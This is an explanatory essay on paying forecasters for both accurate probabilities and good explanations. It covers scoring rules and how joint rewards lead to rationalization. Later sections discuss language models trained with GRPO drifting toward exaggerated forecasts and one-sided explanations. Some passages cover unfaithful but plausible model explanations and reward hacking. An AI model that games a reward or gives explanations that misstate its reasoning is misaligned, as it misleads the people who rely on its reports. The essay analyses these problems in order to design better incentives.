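# Rewarding accurate forecasts and good explanations together without rewarding rationalization

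## Forecasts, explanations and rationalization

A forecast is a probability that someone reports for an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 60% chance that a parliament will pass its budget by 31 March. Forecasters often add an explanation, a text supporting the number, which much of the literature calls a rationale. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the intelligence analyst who sends a memo with an estimate and the investment committee that reads a written thesis behind a recommendation. Explanations are also collected in forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for real events and an organizer scores them afterwards. One tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 collected more than 400,000 explanations. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now produce both forecasts and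 explanations.

Events eventually show how accurate a forecast was, but they do not settle the quality of its explanation, which the buyer usually judges by how it reads. A joint reward is any payment or training signal that depends on both the forecast's accuracy and the explanation's quality. It gives the forecaster a reason to write an explanation that reads well, whether or not it has much to do with how the forecaster reached the forecast. This can lead to rationalization, which means giving reasons that did not produce the forecast, or choosing a forecast because a good story was available for it.

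### Why a buyer wants both

Suppose a forecaster, Ruth, reports a 60% chance that parliament will pass the budget on time and adds a paragraph of explanation. She writes that parliament met the deadline in six of the last ten years, that the governing coalition has a majority of four, and that one small coalition party is threatening to vote against the budget.

Suppose the budget passes. The buyer has learned very little about Ruth, since events with a 60% chance happen most of the time and events with a 40% chance happen often too. A colleague who said 90% on a whim now looks better than she does. A long record helps, but it needs to be longer than most people expect. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always ten percentage points off. With true probabilities around 50%, the worse forecaster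 still has a 16% chance of the better average score after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. At one forecast a month, 100 questions would take about eight years and 400 about thirty-three. MacKay won a departmental World Cup tournament in 2010 by 0.002 over a colleague who was copying bookmakers' odds, and attributes the win to luck. Luck matters more in large tournaments, because there are more mediocre entrants who might get lucky. In simulations by Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the winner was less likely to be among the few best forecasters than intuition suggests.

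The buyer can use Ruth's paragraph before 31 March. Anyone can look up whether parliament met the deadline in six years out of ten, and the same record will be useful for next year's budget. The remark about the small party shows the buyer which news to watch.

Reasons also help a buyer who has more than one forecaster. If Ruth and a second analyst both say 60% because they read the same newspaper column, the second forecast adds nothing. If they relied on separate pieces of evidence that each point towards passage, the buyer may be justified in going above 60%. The buyer can't tell these cases apart from the numbers alone. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) build a formal model of this in which each forecaster's belief is a sum of small pieces of information, some of them shared with other forecasters. The explanation lists the pieces, while the number gives only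 their total. They also point out that writing takes time, so a forecaster who can move the buyer's opinion just as far with a bare number has no reason to write an explanation unless the buyer pays for it in some way.

### Scoring the number

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The most common one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wanted a score that would not reward "hedging", because forecasters often found studying the scoring system easier than studying the weather. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Ruth's 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the budget passes and 0.6² = 0.36 if it fails.

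Two versions of the Brier score are in use. Brier's original adds the squared distances for every possible outcome, both "passes" and "fails", and runs from 0 to 2. Most recent work on yes-or-no questions counts only one outcome, which halves every score and gives a range of 0 to 1. Brier scores from here on use the 0-to-1 scale unless marked otherwise.

The other standard choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better and zero is perfect. Ruth gets ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the budget passes and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it fails.

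Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. If Ruth believes the probability of "passes" is 60%, her expected score for any report is 0.6 times its "passes" score plus 0.4 times its "fails" score. The last column of the table shows a cruder scheme, in which Ruth answers "yes" with the probability she reports and "no" otherwise, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

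| Ruth's report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected right-or-wrong payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| **60%** | **0.24** | **−0.673** | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.25 | −0.696 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.28 | −0.778 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −0.984 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −∞ | **0.60** |

Ruth scores best by reporting her actual belief in the two middle columns, but by reporting certainty in the last. This pattern does not depend on the number 60. For a belief p and a report q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Ruth's report affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. The expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), also has its only peak at q = p. The expected right-or-wrong payment, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), is a straight line in q,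 so its maximum is at one end, which is 100% for any belief above one half. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for an event with a 70% chance.

Scoring people by the probability they gave to the actual outcome sounds fair, but it produces the same straight line. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a weather forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports those beliefs and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun. A milder failure occurs with a rule that scores only whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, which gives Ruth the same expected score for 51%, 60% and 99%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses this rule as its example of one that is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast gets the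 best expected score but an exaggerated one can match it.

The Brier and log scores differ at the extremes. If Ruth believes 60% but reports 100%, she worsens her expected Brier score by 0.16 and her expected log score by an infinite amount. Near her honest forecast, both expected scores barely change. Reporting 62% instead of 60% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0004, so a very small reward for something else, such as an attractive paragraph, may be enough to change her forecast.

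### Incentive compatibility

Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible when honest reporting maximizes the forecaster's expected earnings. A proper scoring rule helps, but incentive compatibility also depends on the rest of the scheme, including how scores determine payment and who decides what happened.

Prizes are the most common way to lose the incentive for honest forecasts. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine two people competing for one prize on one event, which one of them thinks is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both are honest, the 80% forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen, which by her own estimate is one time in five. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it happens, four times in five. The scoring rule is still proper, but she now cares only about coming first, not about her expected score.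 This happens in practice. The creator of the winning model in a 2017 college basketball contest told interviewers that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. A bonus for passing a threshold score can also encourage dishonest reports, and MacKay advises making the bonus proportional to the score.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a steady rate of wrongly resolved questions can also give forecasters a reason to avoid extreme probabilities under the log score. If an organizer records one outcome in fifty wrongly, a forecaster who believes 99.9% does best by reporting about 98%. Saying "in expectation" also assumes that the forecaster cares about average pay and is indifferent to risk. Someone who fears a bad month may move their forecasts towards 50%.

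For language models, the counterpart of payment is reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, a program or a judge gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. This works like an incentive whether or not the model has desires. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the standard reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and so encourages overconfident guessing.

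### Three meanings of explanation quality

No formula as simple as Brier's exists for scoring explanations, partly because people mean different things by a good explanation. Some mean that the reasoning is sound, so the facts are true and the conclusion follows from them. Others mean that the explanation is useful, so a reader forecasts better after reading it. A third meaning is that the explanation is faithful, so it names what actually drove the forecast. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation of a computer model's prediction as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction.

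An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Suppose Ruth copied her 60% from a betting site, then looked up the budget record to have something to write. The record is correct and supports 60%, so the reasoning is sound. But the buyer, who follows this parliament for a living, already knew the record, and Ruth didn't use it to arrive at her number.

Now suppose she copied the number and mentioned that the finance committee had cancelled its last meeting before the deadline. She takes the cancellation as a sign that everyone agrees, which is a poor inference and played no part in her forecast. The buyer, who hadn't heard about the cancellation, draws the opposite conclusion and makes a better forecast as a result, which is the only merit of her paragraph.

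Or she might write, "I had a good feeling about this one, and when I have a good feeling I say 60%." If that is how she reached her forecast, the explanation is perfectly faithful, but it seems to have no other use.

Usefulness and faithfulness are the easiest pair to confuse, because a buyer can measure an explanation's usefulness and may take it as evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example that shows why this inference fails. A program explains its decisions by highlighting parts of its input text. It highlights random meaningful words when its decision is right and random punctuation marks when its decision is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, and their own performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program decides.

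A sound explanation is not necessarily faithful either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing soundness with faithfulness, since correct arguments for an answer exist independently of how a particular model reached it.

Readers can most readily judge an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because a rater who knew how the model really worked would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and takes it for the program's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a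 property of the explanation. People explain to teach, check someone's understanding, assign blame or persuade, and only persuasion calls for plausibility as such. Treating plausibility as an incentive seems right for a joint reward, where the buyer pays the explainer and has some choice about what to pay for. It also fits the suggestion in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that training language models on human approval may work against faithful explanations of their own answers.

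Faithfulness comes in degrees. A written explanation is shorter than the process it describes and must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask how faithful an explanation is for a given purpose. No one can observe faithfulness directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results may disagree across tasks and models.

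### Two forms of rationalization

Ruth's explanation for the forecast she took from the betting site is an example of invented reasons. Her forecast is honest because she does believe 60%, but she didn't reach it through the reasoning in her paragraph. Experiments have found both people and language models giving reasons that weren't the ones behind their answers, and a person who does this may be sincere.

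Even when the number is honest, the reasons can mislead a buyer who relies on them. If the second analyst copied the same betting site but wrote a different paragraph, the buyer sees two arguments that look independent and counts one piece of evidence twice. If the small party withdraws its threat, the buyer will assume that Ruth's 60% should go up, although the betting odds may have reflected the expected withdrawal weeks ago.

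Accuracy scores cannot detect invented reasons, because the Brier score and the log score are calculated only from the forecast and the outcome. Ruth's score would be the same if she had written a different paragraph. Two forecasters who give identical numbers on the same thousand questions will have identical records, even if one describes her thinking exactly and the other makes up every word. A longer record helps distinguish skill from luck, but it doesn't help distinguish true explanations from invented ones.

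The other form of rationalization is changing the forecast to suit the explanation. Ruth believes the probability is 60%, but a paragraph justifying 60% is awkward to write because it has to include considerations on both sides. The case for 80% makes a cleaner, more confident story, so she reports 80% and writes that story. Her paragraph may even be faithful in a perverse sense, since the story is why she reported 80%.

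Bending a forecast reduces measured accuracy, but only slightly. Reporting a 60% belief as 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. In MacKay's comparison, a handicap of that size took about 400 questions to become clear, even with an ideal forecaster to measure against. The buyer has no record of what Ruth privately believed, and a forecaster who bends her numbers looks much like one who is slightly overconfident.

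A proper scoring rule penalizes a forecaster for overstating her confidence to tell a better story. If she believes 60% but reports 80%, her expected Brier score rises from 0.24 to 0.28, where lower is better. She would have no reason to do this if the buyer paid only for accuracy. Once the buyer also pays for the explanation, her choice depends on whether the better story is worth more to her than those 0.04 points.

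## Combining the two scores without bending the forecast

The simplest joint reward adds the two scores together. Let p be the forecast Ruth reports and q the probability she believes (the earlier formulas used these letters the other way round). Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be a judge's rating of her explanation, from 0 to 1. Her reward is

1 − (p − y)² + λQ.

The term before the plus sign is the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better. The explanation weight λ sets how much the explanation rating counts relative to the Brier score. With λ = 0.5, a rise of 0.1 in the rating helps Ruth as much as a fall of 0.05 in her Brier score.

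### Ratings that depend on the number

Ruth's expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + λQ. If the rating doesn't depend on p, and she can pair any explanation with any forecast, then p appears only in the squared term, so she does best by reporting q, however large λ is. Writing the best-rated explanation she can is a separate task.

Suppose the judge finds confident forecasts more impressive, so that Q rises by k for each unit of p. Ruth's expected reward then changes with p at the rate −2(p − q) + λk, which reaches zero at p = q + λk/2. With q = 0.6, λ = 0.5 and k = 0.4, her best report is 0.7. She loses 0.01 in expected accuracy and gains 0.02 from the better rating.

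A smaller λ shrinks this distortion but never removes it, because a small departure from an honest forecast barely reduces accuracy. Halving λ to 0.25 halves the distortion to five percentage points and cuts the loss of accuracy by three quarters, to 0.0025.

The log score holds forecasts in place more firmly near certainty. Under it the best report satisfies p − q = λkp(1 − p), and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With the same λ and k, a forecaster who believes 95% reports 95.8% under the log score and 100% under the Brier score. (The two scores have different units, so the same λ is not quite the same price in both.)

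A judge who has an opinion about the event can also bend the forecast. Suppose the judge believes the probability is j and rates explanations by how close the forecast is to j, so that Q = 1 − (p − j)². Ruth's best report is then (q + λj)/(1 + λ), a weighted average of her belief and the judge's. If she believes 60%, the judge believes 80% and λ is 0.5, she reports 67%. At λ = 1 she reports 70%, halfway between the two beliefs. If she doesn't know j, she uses her average guess of it instead. Her forecast then includes part of the judge's opinion, which looks to the buyer like independent support for that opinion.

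Economists have studied this problem in the workplace. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective performance evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. As the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* summarizes the model, an employee works to estimate a number that the boss can estimate only more roughly. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay and keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and honest reports. A buyer of forecasts is better off than Prendergast's boss because the outcome eventually becomes known and the judge's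 opinion doesn't affect the accuracy score. The boss's position corresponds to a very large λ, at which Ruth's report would approach j.

### The agreement dilemma

An organizer could hide the forecast from the judge so that the number doesn't affect the explanation's rating, but then nobody would check that the explanation supports the forecast. This tradeoff is the central difficulty with joint rewards.

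Suppose the organizer insists on agreement, so that an explanation gets a good rating only if it supports the number beside it. The judge rates Ruth's balanced paragraph for 60% at 0.3 and would rate the cleaner story for 80% at 0.6. If p′ is the other forecast and Q′ the rating of its story, moving there costs her (p′ − q)² in expected accuracy and earns her λ(Q′ − Q). She moves once λ exceeds

(p′ − q)² / (Q′ − Q) = 0.04 / 0.3 = 0.133.

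At λ = 0.1 she stays at 60%. At λ = 0.5 she gives up 0.04 and gains 0.15, so she reports 80%.

The threshold of 0.133 applies only to this one alternative, so it is not a safe ceiling for λ. If a story for 65% would get a rating of 0.4, the threshold for moving there is 0.025. If the rating of the best available story rises linearly from 0.3 at 60% to 0.6 at 80%, then k is 1.5 and even λ = 0.1 moves Ruth's forecast to 67.5%. A ceiling on λ protects the forecast only when no slightly different number has a slightly better story, and an organizer will rarely know whether that is the case.

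Suppose instead that the explanation and the forecast need not agree. Ruth reports 60%, attaches the explanation that supports 80%, and collects its rating of 0.6. Her forecast is now honest and her accuracy score doesn't suffer. But she can write whatever explanation the judge likes best without penalty, so the buyer gets invented reasons for a number she doesn't believe.

Tolerating a gap between the story and the number still leaves Ruth a reason to bend her forecast. If the organizer allows a gap of ten percentage points, she can write the story for 80% and report 70%. She loses only 0.01 by doing this, so the threshold for λ drops from 0.133 to 0.033. She bends her forecast less than she would without the tolerance, but a smaller λ is enough to make her do it.

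Another approach is to deduct whatever a forecaster gains by shifting her forecast. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studied forecasters who care about the decisions their forecasts lead to. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain looks likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proved that payments keep such a forecaster honest only if they equal a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision her report leads to. The same deduction works for a judge's rating. If the organizer knows that the best story for 60% gets 0.3 and the best story for 80% gets 0.6, deducting λ times those amounts leaves Ruth with no reason to shift her forecast.

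But the deduction has to be accurate. Suppose the organizer knows the bonus for each forecast only to within a range of width δ, and deducts the midpoint. Boutilier's bounds imply that Ruth can gain at most δ by misreporting. Under the Brier score, she would therefore bend her forecast by at most √δ, so even a range as narrow as 0.01 allows a bend of up to ten percentage points.

### Products and gates

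One reason to multiply the scores is that an eloquent explanation of a terrible forecast then earns little. Ruth's reward becomes Q × (1 − (p − y)²). If Q doesn't depend on p, she still does best by reporting her belief, since multiplying every possible score by the same positive number doesn't change which report is best. A gate is a product in which Q is either 1 or 0, so the forecaster receives her accuracy score if the explanation passes some standard and nothing if it fails.

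Both are more dangerous than a sum once agreement matters. The table gives Ruth's expected rewards in the example above, using a gate that passes only ratings of at least 0.5.

| Joint reward | Reports 60%, rating 0.3 | Reports 80%, rating 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, λ = 0.1 | **0.79** | 0.78 |
| Sum, λ = 0.5 | 0.91 | **1.02** |
| Product | 0.23 | **0.43** |
| Gate | 0 | **0.72** |

A plain product has no weight λ to lower. Moving from 60% to 80% reduces Ruth's expected accuracy score from 0.76 to 0.72, so under the product, an explanation rated just 6% higher makes the move worthwhile. The gate can distort forecasts even more. If the only explanation that passes is for 0%, Ruth does better by reporting 0%, with an expected reward of 0.4, than by staying at 60% and getting nothing. One advantage of a gate is that it gives no extra reward for exceeding the standard, so if Ruth's plain paragraph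 for 60% already passes, she has no reason to look for a better explanation.

Scores that are never positive reverse these incentives. With the log score, an honest 60% forecast gives Ruth an expected reward of −0.673 if her explanation is rated 1 and −0.067 if it is rated 0.1, so she does better by explaining badly. If failing a gate gives a reward of zero, she does best by failing on purpose, since zero is the highest possible log score. The same happens if an organizer simply negates the Brier score.

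The usual fix is to give unusable answers the worst possible score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, did this when they trained a language model to search news articles and forecast events. An unusable answer received −2, the worst negative Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale. The log score has no worst value, so they gave it a floor at the logarithm of 0.001, about −6.9. They prove that the log score is no longer proper with this floor. A forecaster who believes 99.95% does slightly better by reporting 100%, because the floor limits the penalty for being wrong.

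### Judges who know the outcome

A judge who rates explanations after the event may give higher ratings to those that pointed to the actual outcome. Suppose agreement holds and the rating is the probability Ruth gave to what happened. Adding this rating to the Brier score with weight λ partly restores the linear reward for claiming certainty. If her belief is q, her best report becomes q + λ(q − ½). At λ = 0.5, she reports 65% when she believes 60% and 95% when she believes 80%, so she exaggerates more when she is more confident.

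A milder kind of hindsight separates sums from products. Suppose Ruth's paragraph leans towards "passes", and the judge will rate it 0.8 if the budget passes and 0.4 if it fails, whatever number stands beside it. In a sum, this leaves her forecast alone, because nothing she does to p affects the rating. In a product, her accuracy counts twice as much in the world where the budget passes, and she tilts her report towards that world. Her best report is

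p = 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75.

Witkowski and colleagues point out the same fault in contests that divide each forecaster's score by everyone's total score, because that total can differ between outcomes.

Forecasting platforms have made this mistake even without a judge. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined Good Judgment Open and related sites, which multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime during which they had an active forecast. That share depends on when the question ends. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. The first two weeks are therefore the question's whole lifetime if the event happens, but only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the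 best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks and 0% afterwards.

An organizer can avoid hindsight bias by using an outcome-blind judge, who scores explanations without knowing how the question resolved. The surest way to keep the judge blind is to collect the ratings before the event.

### Prizes for the top few

All of this assumes that Ruth wants the highest expected reward, not a prize for coming first. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can be strictly incentive-compatible.

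Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament in which a contestant competed against 30 other players on five questions about quantities, and the top three won prizes. If the contestant knew the true probability distribution for every question and reported it honestly, they won a prize 13.5% of the time. They could raise this to 16.2% by distorting one forecast and to 17.3% by distorting two.

Asking a large number of questions need not cure this, though many organizers hope it will. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) gave a counterexample in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. One contestant knows the true probabilities, which are all 10% or 90%, and everyone else knows nothing and reports about 50%. With 32 or more questions, the expert is more likely to win if she reports 70% where she believes 90%. She has a reason to hedge to protect her likely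 lead, while the others have a reason to exaggerate because a gamble is their only hope of catching up. The paper also shows that two contestants stay roughly honest if each is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and both think they have a chance of winning.

A prize for the best joint reward would probably add to these distortions. A contestant who writes dull paragraphs starts behind on Q and so benefits from taking risks with the forecast. Prizes can also discourage good explanations, since rivals can use any insight a forecaster publishes. Sempere and Lawsen describe a tournament on AI progress whose organizers began to require at least three comments from each participant. They also heard from one of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus, the platform that ran it, who reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money.

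A lottery can restore the incentive for honest forecasting when there is only one prize to give. In the design by Witkowski and colleagues, each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which rises or falls by 1/n times the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. Her chance of winning rises linearly with her own score, so she maximizes it by maximizing her expected score. This works for any score between 0 and 1, so an organizer could use a joint reward rescaled to that range. But the lottery preserves the score's incentives, so a joint reward that distorts forecasts will still distort them.

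### Limited effort

Even when the formula gives Ruth no reason to misreport, time she spends polishing a paragraph leaves less time for finding out about the budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic model of this problem. An agent divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others, and pay for one task draws effort away from the rest. Their leading example is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, the agent works on two tasks at once only when an extra hour earns the same in both.

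For example, say Ruth has ten hours to split between research and writing. If r hours of research lower her expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.25 − 0.04√r, and w hours of writing earn her explanation a rating of 0.2√w, then an extra hour is worth the same in both tasks when w/r = 25λ².

| λ | Hours of research | Hours of writing | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
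| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 0.137 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0.161 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 0.193 | 0.57 |

Ruth reports exactly what she believes in every row, so a check for dishonest forecasts would find nothing wrong, but her beliefs become less accurate as λ rises. The loss in accuracy could be smaller in practice if writing out her reasons also helps her think. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for tasks that make each other easier, and in that case paying for one also increases effort on the other.

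They also show that when an essential part of the job can't be measured at all, the best linear contract may be a fixed wage, provided the agent will do some work without a bonus. Faithfulness is plausibly the unmeasured part here, because the judge sees only whether the explanation is convincing. If the buyer cares most about a faithful account, this is a reason to pay little or nothing for the rating, and perhaps to weaken the accuracy bonus too.

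They also suggest splitting the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. That would suit a buyer who wants sound background analysis alongside an accurate number. It won't produce a faithful explanation, since the second person doesn't know how the first arrived at the forecast.

Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, found that rewarding an adviser for doing research gives the adviser a reason to overstate the size of the findings when the project under review is expensive and understate it when the project is cheap. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. It treats reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as the same shift of effort towards what the designers measure.

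### When a model explains before it forecasts

The proof that adding the two scores keeps the forecast honest assumed that Ruth could put any number next to any text. That assumption doesn't hold for a language model that writes its explanation first, because each piece of text it produces depends on what came before, so the forecast depends on the explanation. If training makes one-sided explanations more common, forecasts will tend to become more extreme, even if the judge never sees a forecast.

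This can happen with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the event has a 60% chance and λ is 0.5. One answer has a balanced paragraph rated 0.3 and a forecast of 60%, for an expected reward of 0.91. The other has a one-sided paragraph rated 0.6 and a forecast of 80%, for an expected reward of 1.02. Training favors the second answer as a whole, so the exaggerated forecast becomes more likely along with the one-sided paragraph. In the system that Ye and colleagues built, for example, a single number for each forecast, the reward minus the group's average, weights all the text the model generated, including its reasoning and its probabilities.

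A one-sided paragraph followed by an honest 60% would score 1.06 and beat both. The proof refers to this optimum, but training can reward such an answer only after the model happens to write one. It would also be a poor target, since the paragraph would support a different number from the one the model reports.

Standard GRPO adds another distortion by dividing each group's results by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. This spread can depend on the question's outcome, so dividing by it acts like the judge whose ratings depended on what happened. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, training then pushes forecasts toward a tilted probability, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. If a model's forecasts cluster around a true 60%, their Brier scores vary about one and a half times as much when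 the event doesn't happen as when it does, and training pushes the forecasts toward roughly 69%. They also found that the division steadily worsened both Brier and log scores during training, mostly by making forecasts too extreme, while how often the model's top choice was right barely changed. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids the problem.

Dividing also changes what λ means. *GDPO* (2026) points out that after normalization, a pair of answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 looks the same as a pair with 0 and 2, even though the second difference might reflect success on two goals instead of one. It instead normalizes each reward separately and then adds them. For a joint reward, this would still divide the accuracy score by a spread that depends on the outcome, so the tilt could remain. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that rewards that tend to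 rise together increase each other's influence on the sum. An explanation score that tracks accuracy may therefore count for more than its λ suggests. The choice of accuracy score also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that strictly proper scores can give different training signals in finite samples even though they share the same best report.

### AlphaBet's condition

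One kind of extra reward leaves the best forecasts unchanged at any weight. Ye and colleagues needed one because their system, AlphaBet, has to give answers that a program can read. They added a format reward to the negative Brier score. It penalized malformed answers by up to 1 and calls to nonexistent tools by up to 0.5, and a valid answer incurred no penalty.

The proof assumes that the extra reward is never positive and that at least one policy, or way of answering, achieves the best possible accuracy and passes every check. A policy's total reward then can't exceed its accuracy score, which can't exceed the best possible score. A policy that forecasts best and passes every check reaches that limit, and any other policy that reaches it must also forecast as well as possible and incur no penalties.

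An organizer can write an explanation reward in the same form, as λ(Q − 1), which is zero for a perfect rating and negative otherwise. For Ruth, the second condition then requires that her best explanation for an honest 60% can get full marks. In the earlier example it gets 0.3 while the story for 80% gets 0.6, so the condition fails and she moves to 80% once λ passes 0.133. If the judge checks only that she names her sources, gives the considerations on both sides and states what would change her mind, a good explanation for any forecast can score 1. She then has no reason to move, whatever λ is. The condition is easy to meet with requirements like these, which suit every forecast equally, but hard to meet if the judge rates anything like persuasiveness.

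The result concerns the best possible policy, and Ye and colleagues caution that raising the total reward doesn't always improve the forecasts. During training, a model may gain more from avoiding penalties than from forecasting better. The condition also doesn't make an explanation faithful, since Ruth could pass all three checks with considerations she looked up after copying her number from a betting site.

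## Whether ratings and checklists of explanation quality track accuracy

Under a joint reward, the buyer pays for whatever the rating Q measures. Buyers usually hope Q measures good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate forecasts. But they already pay for accuracy through the Brier score, so a rating that only predicted the Brier score would be a second, noisier payment for the same thing. Such a rating would still be useful before the event, when no Brier score exists, and for telling skill from luck when a forecaster has answered only a few questions. Its value for either purpose depends on how closely it tracks accuracy.

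### Early text analysis

Researchers began by counting words and grammatical features. Schwartz (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, compared the comments that forecasters rated highly with those that improved other people's forecasts. Comment length alone was a strong predictor. Raters also favored comments about business dealings and material things, though these comments were no more useful than others.

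Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters in their sample from Good Judgment Open. The accurate group wrote more (an average of 69 words against 47), used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often and expressed uncertainty more often. A program using only the text correctly identified a forecaster's group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

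Zong and colleagues found the opposite pattern for uncertainty when they compared forecasts by the same person. In company earnings forecasts from 19 financial analysts, the analysts' more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements than their own less accurate ones. They suggest that skilled forecasters hedge more in general, but that any one person is more often right when they feel sure. If so, a bonus for hedged wording would favor each person's weaker forecasts, even though comparisons between people would seem to support it.

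Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for two habits that psychologists associate with good judgment. One is using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases such as the last ten budgets. The other is dialectical complexity, which means weighing considerations that support different conclusions. In data from the 2011–2015 tournament, these had correlations of .32 and .28 with a forecaster's accuracy over a year. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) In the final year, forecasters also ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. These ticks were less informative than what the forecasters wrote. They had a correlation of .15 with accuracy, compared with .33 for a program that searched the text for signs of a comparison class.

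### Sixty reasoning patterns

Language models made it possible to score reasoning that word counts miss. In the largest such study, the 2026 paper *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski and colleagues again used data from the same tournament. They kept each forecaster's first explanation on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This removed much filler, including more than 37,000 copies of the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast", and left 55,463 pairs of forecasts and explanations.

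The team wrote plain-language descriptions of sixty reasoning patterns and guessed in advance whether each would go with better or worse accuracy. "Statistical Reasoning", for instance, means using past cases or data, and "Simplification Bias" means oversimplifying a complex situation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored every explanation 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern, at a total cost of about $400. It detected causal reasoning in 77% of explanations and statistical reasoning in only 19%.

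The team combined the sixty numbers into one score using LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. They first dropped ten patterns that almost never appeared. They then split the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four groups and scored the explanations in the fifth, repeating this until every explanation had a score. An explanation's score is therefore a prediction of its forecast's accuracy, measured by how much better the forecast's Brier score was than that of the local crowd, the median of the previous eleven forecasters on the question.

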